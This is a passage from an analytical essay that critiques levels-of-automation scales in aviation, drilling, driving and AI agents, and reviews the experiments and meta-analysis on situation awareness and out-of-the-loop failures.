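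The objection is too strong, because levels have been used to give engineers definite advice. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a National Academies panel, recommended high automation of decisions where uncertainty and risk are low. Where they are greater, it advised engineers to stop at a computer that suggests a preferred option, which corresponds to level 4 of the 2000 version. Engineers who wanted to go further would have to prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. For a risky task, this gives an engineer a reason not to build a program that reroutes an aircraft unless the controller objects in time. The advice also withstands the objection about ordering, because it needs only one clear boundary, between suggesting an action and taking it.

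A level of automation leaves most of the design undecided. Jamieson and Skraaning list questions that arose while engineers were planning how people would run highly automated nuclear plants. These included whether operators should deal with many automated agents, each in charge of a component, or with a single agent that represents them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with the agent privately or everybody should hear. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. A better scale would not have helped, because these questions concern the number of agents and how information flows among the crew.

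### Airlines and drilling engineers

A working group on flight-deck automation reported to the FAA in 2013 that several airlines had at first instructed pilots using explicit levels of automation, arranged in a simple and rigid hierarchy. After training crews and flying with these definitions, several of the airlines concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can independently select the autopilot, the autothrottle, the flight management system and the flight director, which displays the movements needed to follow a path. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

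Four features that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations. A scale that adds one feature at each level has only five levels, so it leaves out 11 combinations, and pilots may need one of those when something goes wrong. Some policies told confused pilots to turn off all the automation and fly manually until they had resolved the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, because on some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

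A level also doesn't specify which mode a system is in. The working group found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents it reviewed, and airlines told it that modes commonly change without a direct command from the pilot. For example, an aircraft that cannot stay on its planned vertical path with the current settings may switch to holding a speed. The amount of automation is the same, but the aircraft behaves differently.

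The finding about levels comes mostly from interviews. The group doesn't give the number of airlines or compare safety before and after they changed their policies. The airlines' experience also concerns rules for using a flight deck, which the group distinguishes from rules for designing one. But these airlines at first favoured levels and changed their minds after trying them, for the reason Bradshaw and colleagues gave in the same year.

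The evidence from drilling bears more directly on design, but there is much less of it. Jamieson recalls a workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers in September 2014 at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, went through the 1978 levels and Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. A technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, surprised, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

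This is one participant's memory of a silence at a meeting, and Jamieson does not describe what the engineers had tried to do with the levels. He and Skraaning suggest that a taxonomy can appeal to practitioners at first but not survive beyond the conceptual stage of design. Their suggestion is compatible with Kaber's advice to start with a taxonomy at that stage.

### The driving levels

SAE International anticipated some of these objections when it defined its driving levels. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a level applies to the features in use at a given moment. One car can therefore be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. The 2018 edition had added that the levels are labels, not ranks, and do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or the order of deployment.

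The standard does not cover automatic emergency braking or lane keeping assistance. Jamieson and Skraaning objected to their exclusion from the 2016 edition because such systems intervene in speed and steering, which are central to the standard's own definition of driving. They wondered how well a taxonomy without these systems could support design and regulation. The April 2021 edition still excludes both. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

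SAE International explains that systems such as emergency braking intervene only momentarily, when there may be a hazard, and so don't change the driver's role. This is reasonable for a standard about roles, because a car that occasionally brakes by itself still needs a driver the rest of the time. But it gives odd results if readers treat a driving level as an amount of automation. Emergency braking selects an action and carries it out without approval, which puts that decision at about level 7 on the 1978 scale, while the car may be at Level 0 on the driving scale. A buyer can't tell from a car's level how well it avoids crashes, since cars at any level may have these features.

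The roles are also the ones that designers expect people to play. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Canellas and Haga quote the standard, in which the drafters state that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intent. A pilot who keeps overriding the automation therefore doesn't change its level, because the level describes the design. But this also means that a level is no evidence of how drivers behave, which is the evidence a safety regulator needs most.

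The recent market for these cars shows the problem with putting two properties on one scale. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes carmakers retreating from Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road and the manufacturer is liable. Until recently these systems worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h, and they cost €6,000 to €7,000. BMW is dropping its system from the new 7 Series, S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025.

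Meanwhile the same companies sell "Level 2+", a label that is not in the standard. Under the United Nations rules for driver assistance, these systems can steer hands-free on highways and change lanes without a command from the driver, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

| | Level 3 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Must the driver supervise? | No, while the system is active | Yes, at all times |
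| Where it works | A narrow set of roads, speeds and weather conditions | A much wider set of highways |
| Who is liable | The manufacturer | The driver |

In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, Level 3 allows more self-directedness, while Level 2+ has more self-sufficiency if measured by the range of conditions in which the system can steer, so neither is simply more automated. SAE International orders them by who must supervise, which is a sensible basis for liability. A carmaker that treated the levels as successive steps in development would have expected Level 3 to replace Level 2, but customers preferred a better Level 2. Cost and slow regulation also contributed to the retreat from Level 3, so the numbering is not to blame for it.

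The argument for keeping the driving levels is that they provide a shared vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, says the standard gave engineers common terms and later expanded to include the human roles in driving automation. SAE International published this assessment of its own standard, so it isn't independent. But even people who dislike the levels use them to specify which cars they mean.

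### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a scale of five levels based on the user's role. An AI agent here is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as searching the web or running code. The essay defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is usually a person but can be another agent.

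| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and can pause the agent but not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, helps when the agent is stuck, and signs off on important actions |
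| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off |

To show that developers can choose the level, the essay keeps the agent, its tools and the request the same and changes only the user's part. The user asks for a research report on generative AI use in the United States. At level 1, the user searches for sources while the agent suggests queries and summarizes what the user finds. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, and the user can tell it to postpone the data analysis until they have seen its research questions. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, with code and figures, from the original request alone.

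This scale avoids the charge of treating autonomy as one thing because it separates autonomy from capability, much as Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-directedness from self-sufficiency. It also treats "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it, as separate. A developer can restrict agency by limiting the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. The Mars rovers would be easy to describe in these terms as capable machines with low autonomy.

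It largely answers the complaint that levels aren't human-centred, because it defines each level by the user's role. It also handles simultaneous work better than the 1978 scale, since at level 2 the user and the agent do different tasks in parallel and tell each other about progress and problems.

A proposal for "autonomy certificates" partly accounts for context. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The certificate would need renewal if the developer added a tool or moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. As with the operational design domain, the level is meaningful only with the conditions attached to it.

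The ordering problem remains because the five roles combine how often the agent asks for the user's involvement with how much the user can intervene without being asked. Both decrease from level 2 to level 5, but a developer could easily vary them separately. For example, an agent could ask for help only when it is stuck, as at level 4, but let the user stop it, edit its work and take over at any moment, as at level 2. This would be a good design for many purposes, but the scale has no obvious place for it.

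A user's assigned role may also differ from what the user actually does. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is nominally at level 4 but has about as much influence as an observer at level 5. The essay raises the danger of such rubber-stamping as an open question. In a related example, a level 5 agent earns money unaided, while a level 4 agent succeeds only after a user gives a simple approval. A safety framework might rate the level 4 agent as safer, though in practice the two carry similar risks.

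The essay's suggested method for measuring autonomy causes a bigger difficulty. In an "assisted evaluation", the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user gives it approvals, as at level 4, and then feedback, as at level 3, becoming more involved each round until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to pass.

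Suppose the required success rate is 80 per cent. Agent A is very capable, but its developers made it ask for approval before important actions. It stalls when left alone but completes 95 per cent of the tasks with approvals, so the test puts it at level 4. Agent B is much less capable and never asks for anything. It completes 50 per cent of the tasks alone and passes only when a user edits its plan and takes over some of the work, so the test puts it at level 2. B has more autonomy than A by the essay's definition, since its developers designed it to operate without a user. The test ranks A higher because it measures how much help each agent needs, which depends largely on capability.

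B's result would be a sound guide to how closely to supervise it. But the certificate the essay proposes is meant to show that an agent behaves at a given level and no higher, and B behaves like a level 5 agent when nobody steps in. B combines high self-directedness with low self-sufficiency, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. To detect this, a tester would have to record separately how often an agent asks for help and how often it needs help.

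## The reply that levels rest on theories of human cognition

A scale with a few steps out of order can still be useful if each step predicts something about the operator. Kaber and Endsley make this claim for their scale. They present levels of automation as a way to prevent out-of-the-loop problems, so a designer who chooses a level for a machine is also predicting how well the operator will understand the system and cope when it fails.

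The claim also bears on the charge of substitution, because someone who picks a level for its effect on the operator can't consistently believe that automation leaves the operator's work unchanged.

### From a level to a missed failure

The argument has four steps:

1. The level determines which information processing the person still does, such as working out options or choosing between them.
2. That processing affects how engaged the person is and what they pay attention to.
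3. Engagement and attention affect situation awareness.
4. Situation awareness affects how soon the person notices a failure and how well they take over.

If the computer stops working, a captain who only pressed "accept" on its detour may not know the storm's speed or the fuel on board, both of which they would have had to check to plot the detour themselves.

Kaber and Endsley describe three roles that automation tends to leave to people. A supervisor watches a computer run a process and steps in if it goes wrong. A monitor waits for a particular event, such as a pointer moving too far on a gauge. A passive information processor follows what another person or a computer is doing and accepts or rejects it. Kaber and Endsley argue that people do badly in all three roles because they no longer control the process directly. Their attention lapses, they trust a reliable machine too much, and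 they lose track of what is happening. Their skill at manual control also fades, which makes recovery harder even for someone who understands the situation.

One of their examples is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The flaps and slats, movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift, were in the wrong position for takeoff. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of this mistake. The system failed, and they did not check the flaps and slats themselves.

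Studies of pilots support some parts of the argument better than others. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarizes a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported how often their thoughts wandered from the task. The figure was 21 per cent when the flight went as planned and 7 per cent when it did not. Attention seems to drift when a flight demands little, but these figures compare quiet and eventful flights, not levels of automation.

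The evidence on how automation affects pilots' skills is mixed. In one study that Gawron describes, instructors rated 110 professional pilots in simulated flight, and those who used automation had weaker manual skills and checked their instruments less effectively. But researchers who varied the automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator concluded that pilots retained both skills and lost cognitive ones. The pilots navigated worse with older radio beacons than with the flight management computer. If the second study is right, practicing manual flying will not protect the cognitive skills that are most at risk.

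Kaber and Endsley's advice on choosing a level is harder to reconcile with their account of the operator. They tell the designer to list the functions, break them into tasks, and match each task to the abilities of the person or the computer. Dekker and Woods object to this kind of matching because abilities change with use. Kaber and Endsley themselves list the decay of manual skill among the effects of automation. A designer who accounted for that decay would match tasks to the abilities an operator will have after a year in the job, but Kaber and Endsley offer no way to estimate those abilities.

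### The navigation task of 1995

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested the argument on a navigation task. They automated the task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, and then made it fail. Gawron lists the five levels they distinguished, in which "AI" refers to the expert system.

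| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored AI | Decides, and acts unless the person objects | Can only veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had while working with the program was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people had stopped working through the problem themselves.

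Gawron also reproduces a chart from the article showing the percentage of correct responses by level of automation before the failure. The percentage was highest for people who had worked manually and lowest for those who had worked under full automation. Gawron treats it as a measure of performance, but Endsley and Kiris describe the loss of performance as slower decisions, so the responses may have measured awareness instead.

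The results fit the argument well, but they do not establish every step. The level of automation could have affected awareness and decision time separately, so the two could have changed together without one causing the other. A stricter test would keep the level constant and change awareness by some other means, such as a better display. If people then decided faster after a failure, that would indicate that awareness affects decision time, as the theory claims.

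### The control task of 1999

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of their taxonomy in the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their 1997 paper describes the experiment in more detail. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. A partly eliminated box earned nothing, and there were always too many boxes to eliminate, so participants needed a strategy for choosing among them.

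The students did four trials of ten minutes each. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. With this method, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), experimenters can score the answers against the actual state of the simulation.

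| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Levels 2 and 3, where the person plans and the computer helps to carry out the plan | Level 1, and levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where person and computer generate options together |
| Boxes missed | Levels 7 and 8 | Level 1 |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the person took part in carrying out actions | Levels 3 and 8, where the person or the computer queued boxes in advance |
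| Understanding of priorities and progress | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | Levels 1 to 5, and level 7 |

Kaber and Endsley conclude that intermediate levels improved performance, which is true of the first two measures. But no level was best overall. Automated decision making, level 8, was among the best for understanding and for avoiding missed boxes, and among the worst for the number of boxes dealt with and for recovery. A designer has to decide which of these measures matters most before using the results to choose a level.

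The situation awareness results fit the theory poorly. In the navigation task, people with less control lost awareness, but in the control task, people understood the situation better at levels where they did not have to choose a strategy alone. Those levels included full automation, where they did nothing. Kaber and Endsley explain that choosing a strategy, on top of planning and monitoring, left people too little time to look at the boxes. *Level of automation effects* also reports lower workload when the computer helped with the choice, which supports this explanation.

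So a level can affect awareness in two opposite ways. Taking work away makes people less engaged, which reduces awareness, but it also gives overloaded people time to look around, which increases awareness. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the job determines which effect is larger. Suppose a person can do at most 10 units of mental work a minute, and let

awareness = work done − 2 × work left undone.

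| Job | Work demanded | Work done | Work left undone | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow job by hand | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Slow job with automated choices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast job by hand | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast job with automated choices | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The same change of level lowers awareness from 6 to 2 in the slow job and raises it from 2 to 9 in the fast one, so a designer who knew only the level could not predict the effect.

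The experiment also gave little support to the last step of the argument, that better awareness leads to better recovery. People recovered better at levels where they still helped carry out actions, such as 2 and 4, but they understood the situation less well at those levels. At level 8, they understood it well but recovered slowly. Kaber and Endsley suggest that people who queued boxes in advance were thinking about future tasks and ignored what was happening at the time, including the computer's failure.

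This does not refute the theory, because the experimenters measured understanding and recovery in separate trials, and the questions that revealed the differences were about the boxes, not the computer. Endsley's later slides divide awareness into knowledge of the environment, of the task and of the automation, and a person could have the first two and lack the third. But a defender who relies on this distinction has to accept that the 1999 experiment did not measure the kind of awareness that mattered most for recovery.

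The results for separate levels have other limits. Thirty people did four trials each, for a total of 120 trials and an average of 12 per level, of which six tested recovery. In each failure, the computer also handed back control for a fixed minute. This is more like an autopilot disconnecting than an autopilot masking a failing engine, as happened in Kaber and Endsley's Boeing 747 example.

### Whether situation awareness is a folk model

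The argument from levels to failures depends on situation awareness, which some critics of levels doubted was a scientific concept. Dekker and Hollnagel raised this objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), two years after *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. According to the 2008 reply by Parasuraman and colleagues, the critics held that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation were "folk models", meaning everyday ideas that had technical names but lacked strong evidence and could not be proved wrong by any observation.

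Kaber and Endsley attribute accidents such as the Detroit crash to a loss of situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that the crew took off with the flaps in the wrong position, the explanation is circular, because "loss of situation awareness" then just means that the crew did not know about the flaps. It would also fit any accident in which a crew overlooked something.

Parasuraman and colleagues answer that researchers can measure all three constructs through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argue that the constructs are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be false. In SAGAT, for example, an experimenter freezes a simulation and asks a pilot for the aircraft's altitude. The answer is right or wrong whether or not the flight later goes badly, so explaining the outcome by the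 pilot's awareness is not circular.

Researchers still measure the constructs in this way. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 24 Army aviators do simulated tasks with adaptive automation. It varied how clearly the display explained the automation and whether the aviators or the system started each handover. The researchers recorded performance separately from SAGAT scores, workload ratings, and physiological signals such as heart activity and pupil size.

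The reply answers the charge that nobody can measure situation awareness, but it does not show that awareness explains what happens after a failure. The 1999 experiment is good evidence that awareness is distinct from performance, because people at level 8 had high awareness but performed poorly when the computer failed. This result is in tension with the defenders' position that awareness explains recovery, since it suggests that a level that improves awareness may not improve recovery.

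A narrower version of the charge that nothing could prove the constructs wrong also still holds. Since automation can lower awareness by reducing engagement and raise it by reducing workload, a researcher can explain either result afterwards. The theory becomes testable when the researcher predicts which effect will be larger. In the example with invented numbers, the researcher would need to estimate the job's workload before automating it. Parasuraman and colleagues defend workload as a measurable construct, so researchers can make such predictions.

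Critics who give up concepts such as awareness and trust entirely would also find it hard to test machines against their own standards. Dekker and Woods want machines that are good team players, and Bradshaw and colleagues complain of people who trust a machine too much. To check whether a machine met either standard, a designer would have to find out what its operators knew about it and how far they relied on it, which would require something very like measures of awareness and trust.

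### A model in which level is one factor

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, made levels of automation part of a broader human-autonomy system oversight model, which combines several decades of research on situation awareness, monitoring, trust and out-of-the-loop problems. The model addresses what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

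The conundrum does not imply that reliable automation makes a system less safe. Let *N* be the number of failures and *c* the share of them that the operator catches. The number of failures that nobody catches is

*U* = *N*(1 − *c*).

In an invented example, a machine fails 100 times in 10,000 hours and its operator catches 90 per cent of the failures, so 10 go uncaught. A better machine fails only 10 times in the same period, but its operator has become less attentive and catches 40 per cent, so 6 go uncaught. The machine fails a tenth as often, but uncaught failures drop by only 40 per cent. With a smaller improvement in the machine, the result can be worse than before. If failures fall from 100 to 50 and the share the operator catches falls from 90 to 70 per cent, 15 go uncaught.

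Choosing a lower level is one way to increase *c*. Endsley's model and her 2018 slides describe several others. The table shows how they apply to the airliner near a storm.

| Feature | What the designer decides | In the storm example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How much of a function the machine does | Whether the captain or the computer chooses the detour |
| Adaptive automation | When the level changes | Whether the computer takes over as the storm gets closer |
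| Granularity of control | How detailed the person's instructions must be | Whether the captain enters each waypoint or just "pass north of the storm" |
| Interface | What the person can see of the machine's state, mode and reasons | Whether the display shows how old the weather data are |
| Robustness | How wide a range of conditions the machine can handle | Whether the computer can deal with two storms that merge |
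| Span of control | How many functions the machine covers | Whether it also manages speed and fuel |

The interface can matter a great deal even when the level of automation stays the same. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Both modes are at the same level of automation, but a clearer display of which mode was active might have prevented the crash.

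Broad instructions such as "pass north of the storm" save work. But the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on how people work with AI systems, warns that they can also lead people to queue more tasks in advance and lose awareness of what the machine is doing. Kaber and Endsley gave the same explanation for the slow recovery at levels 3 and 8 in the 1999 experiment. The report also points out that good explanations from a machine help only when somebody is looking at them. A display that shows the age of the weather data doesn't help a captain who is talking to the cabin crew, unless something draws attention to it.

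In the slides, Endsley also asks how people can know whether the system is working, whether it is getting good data, whether conditions are within those its programmers planned for, and whether its actions will serve the operator's goals. A designer could put these questions to operators as a test of trust. Operators who can answer them have grounds for relying on the machine or stepping in, but the level of automation doesn't determine any of the answers.

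The oversight model is a more convincing theory of the operator than the argument from level alone, and it could explain why the 1995 and 1999 experiments disagree about awareness. But each factor it adds makes the level less informative, because two systems at the same level can differ in five other respects, and a designer has to know all of them to predict how an operator will perform. Kaber recommends using the model early in design to get a "big picture" of the factors to consider, which is a more modest use than prediction.

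### Kaber's position in 2018

Kaber's *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018) is more tentative than the 1997 paper. According to EE World Online, the conceptual criticisms he discusses include that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they don't address the right question about design. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he acknowledges that experiments on levels gave conflicting results, and that the outcome of work with automation probably depends on more than human information processing. He is open to models based on teamwork or trust.

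His most important concession was that if researchers cannot connect what they observe at each level to a theoretical description, "such descriptions have little import in terms of systems design". By this standard, a taxonomy fails if people working at a given level don't behave roughly as the theory predicts, even if the levels are logically tidy and the theory is plausible.

Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report two reasons: levels are "handy", and researchers have nothing better to offer designers, so they should not discard levels until a replacement is ready.

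His remedy was a more detailed taxonomy, which he called descriptive. An ordinary level specifies what the person and the machine do. A descriptive level would also describe how people respond, including their performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. Using SAE International's driving levels as an example, he argued that the driver at Level 3 should be more involved than the standard implies, particularly in navigating, watching the road, checking the system and intervening.

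This would fix the weakness that the 1999 results revealed, because designers would no longer have to infer an operator's awareness from the level. It would also require a lot of data. Three kinds of response in two kinds of condition make six predictions for each level, or 36 for the six driving levels. Separate predictions for motorways, country roads and city streets, for example, would raise the total to 108, before accounting for differences between drivers.

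Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will collect so much data. They quote Price, who judged in 1985 that allocation methods depended on quantities of human performance data that did not exist and "probably never will". They also doubt that more detail would help. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should build prototypes, observe how people use them and draw principles from what they see. They suspect the predictions fail because the concepts are faulty. Jordan gave the same explanation in 1963 for the lack of progress in function allocation.

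They rebut Kaber's two reasons persuasively. A model that predicts badly does not help someone design a nuclear plant's control room, and the lack of a replacement does not make it accurate. But their own explanation needs more support. Faulty concepts would produce poor predictions, and so would sound concepts in a model that left out the interface and the workload. The two tasks described above suggest that the second explanation is worth considering, since a model that included workload could fit both sets of results on awareness.

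Other contributors to the same journal issue tried to save parts of the approach. Wickens, who co-authored the 2000 model, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's slides, Alex Kirlik raised a different problem, that people adapt to automation in ways designers did not intend, for example by settling for a solution that is good enough. A descriptive level based on how people behave in their first week with a system could therefore be wrong by their tenth week.

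### The National Academies' account

*Human-AI Teaming* gives the account of this dispute with the most official weight. The National Academies set up the committee that wrote it in May 2021 for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and gave it nine months to report. The committee attributes three criticisms jointly to Bradshaw and colleagues, the Defense Science Board, and Dekker and Woods: that taxonomies of levels lack a scientific basis or usefulness, that they concentrate on fixed allocation of functions, and that they treat people and automation as "functionally substitutable".

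The committee then writes that Kaber and Endsley refuted these claims in their 2018 articles. It credits them with four points:

- Taxonomies give a precise meaning to "semi-autonomous" by showing the ways in which people and machines can share control of a function.
- They provide a systematic way to determine how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, with links to cognitive theory.
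- Levels can change over time and need not be fixed.
- System designers cannot avoid the decisions that levels describe.

The summary combines different criticisms into one. The Board, for instance, objected to using levels as a development plan, not to using them as a fixed allocation of functions.

"Refuted" is also too strong. The third point refutes the claim that the scales require a fixed allocation. The first and fourth show that levels have some use, which not every critic denied. None of the four directly addresses substitution. The second comes closest, because a researcher who uses levels to study how automation changes awareness is not assuming that the person's work stays the same. But Kaber's article is an odd one to cite as a refutation, because he had made the usefulness of levels depend on a connection between theory and observation that he thought researchers had yet to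 make securely.

Endsley's role as committee chair, listed by the National Academies, may help to explain the wording. The chapter also takes its main diagram and its summary of research on levels from her papers. Her involvement does not make the account wrong, and the committee had ten other members, but the report is not an independent assessment of her side of the argument.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee is more cautious. It finds that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome out-of-the-loop problems. Citing a book by Woods and Hollnagel, it observes that people often change their behaviour unpredictably in response to automation. It also lists the lack of models that predict how people and AI systems perform together as a research gap, and describes work on interdependence by Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues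 as promising. The committee recommends this research, which suggests that it did not consider the critics fully answered.

### Whether the theory supports the steps

The theory holds that what people know about a system depends on which information processing they still do. If that is right, it would justify dividing the work into functions, as the four columns of Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy do, but not the taxonomy's ten rows or their order.

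The results of the 1999 experiment suggest some of the steps are not needed. Kaber and Endsley found no significant performance difference between levels 5, 6 and 8 that they could attribute to who did the selecting, and none between human selection at level 7 and computer selection at level 9. Their main conclusions are about functions, so a designer can apply them without knowing the number of any level. For example, help with carrying out actions was useful until the automation failed, and help with choosing reduced workload.

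The results for generating options are a more serious problem for the order of the levels. If moving up the scale only meant more automation, sharing a function should give results between those of leaving it to the person and giving it to the computer. *Level of automation effects* reports that people did worse when they generated options together with the computer than when either did so alone. Sharing seems to create difficulties of its own, perhaps because a person has to read and compare the computer's proposals while inventing others. An arrangement that is worse than both of its neighbours doesn't fit naturally on a single scale, though a theory of cognition can explain one.

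The taxonomy has no column for advance queuing, the feature that Kaber and Endsley blame for slow recovery. They associate it with levels 3 and 8, but the computer also carries out the actions at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so the entry for implementing does not distinguish the levels with queuing from the others. *Level of automation effects* concludes more broadly that removing people from implementation harms recovery. If the cause is queuing specifically, a designer could keep batch processing and limit the length of the queue.

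The defenders have changed the levels to suit their purposes. Endsley used five levels in 1995 and ten in 1999, and her 2018 slides show six. Sheridan, in O'Reilly's edition of his textbook, writes that a taxonomy of levels can take many different forms. This is reasonable if the levels are experimental conditions, which a researcher should choose to suit the question. It also means that evidence for the theory does not automatically support any particular scale.

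The theory supports letting the captain plot a detour around the storm, because doing so may keep them aware of the weather and the fuel. The 1999 results are a reason not to have the captain and the computer plot it together when time is short. The designer's choice depends on how busy the captain will be and what the captain will need to know if the computer fails.

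## Whether levels predict how people perform

A captain who lets the computer choose and fly every detour should have an easier flight than one who plots them by hand, and more trouble when the computer breaks down. If this trade-off is real, a designer who knows how automated a system is can predict whether performance will improve or worsen, both when it works and when it fails.

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, calls the pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) expects the first failure to be the worst because nobody anticipates it.

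The size of each effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose, with invented scores, that a crew with modest automation scores 80 in routine work and 70 when the automation fails, while a crew with more automation scores 90 and 30. If the automation fails on a share *p* of occasions, the average scores are 80 − 10*p* and 90 − 60*p*, so more automation is better on average if it fails less than one time in five. If the second crew scored 60 during failures instead of 30, more automation would be better if it failed less than half the time. In both cases more automation improves routine work and worsens performance during failures, but a designer might choose differently between them.

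### How the 2014 analysis ranked automation

Individual experiments have given conflicting results about the trade-off, as the 1995 navigation task and the 1999 control task did about situation awareness. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the available studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure of performance.

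The degree of automation, which rises with a higher level or a later stage, does not rank every pair of systems. One computer might analyse a storm completely and leave the captain to find a way round it. Another might leave most of the analysis to the captain but suggest a few detours. The first has a higher level of automation but at an earlier stage, so neither has the higher degree. The analysis was possible because none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair, but a designer may well have to choose between two such systems.

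Onnasch and colleagues separated performance while the automation worked from performance after it broke down completely, when people had to do the task by hand. They also collected workload ratings, scores on secondary tasks and measures of situation awareness. Some awareness measures were direct, such as answers to questions during a pause, and others were errors, such as following advice without noticing it was wrong.

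Parasuraman and colleagues' defence is that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. Counting errors as lost awareness weakens this defence, because it makes a link between lost awareness and errors partly true by definition.

### What the correlation records

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment. The better of two conditions received the higher rank if they differed significantly, and otherwise the two were tied. The researchers then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks, to test whether performance rose or fell with the degree of automation.

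Tau is calculated by scoring every pair of conditions. A pair scores 1 if performance was better in the more automated condition, −1 if it was worse, and 0 if the two tied. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, tau is the sum of these scores divided by √(number of pairs × number of untied pairs). For example, three levels make three pairs. If the two lower levels tie and performance is worse at the highest level than at either of them, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.816.

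| Performance at low, medium and high automation | Tau |
|---|---|
| Improves at each step | 1 |
| Low and medium tie, high is worse | −0.816 |
| Low is best, medium and high tie | −0.816 |
| Medium is best, low and high tie | 0 |
| No significant differences | 0 |

Of the two results that score −0.816, one gives a designer reason to avoid the highest level, and the other gives reason to avoid every level above the lowest. The zeros are a bigger problem, because an experiment in which the level made no detectable difference gets the same score as one in which the medium level was clearly best. Kaber and Endsley had recommended intermediate levels, but tau cannot detect an advantage for them because it measures only a steady rise or fall.

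The analysis lists −0.816 for routine performance in an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues on routing unmanned aircraft. Three levels with one tie would produce that value, and so would four levels that split into two tied pairs, since −4/√(6 × 4) is also −0.816. Readers therefore cannot tell from the value how many levels the experiment had, which of them led to poor performance, or whether the difference was a second or a minute.

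Ties also depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose three levels produce average scores of 90, 80 and 70. With 200 participants, all the differences may be significant, in which case tau is −1. With six participants and the same averages, there may be no significant differences, in which case tau is 0.

### The average results

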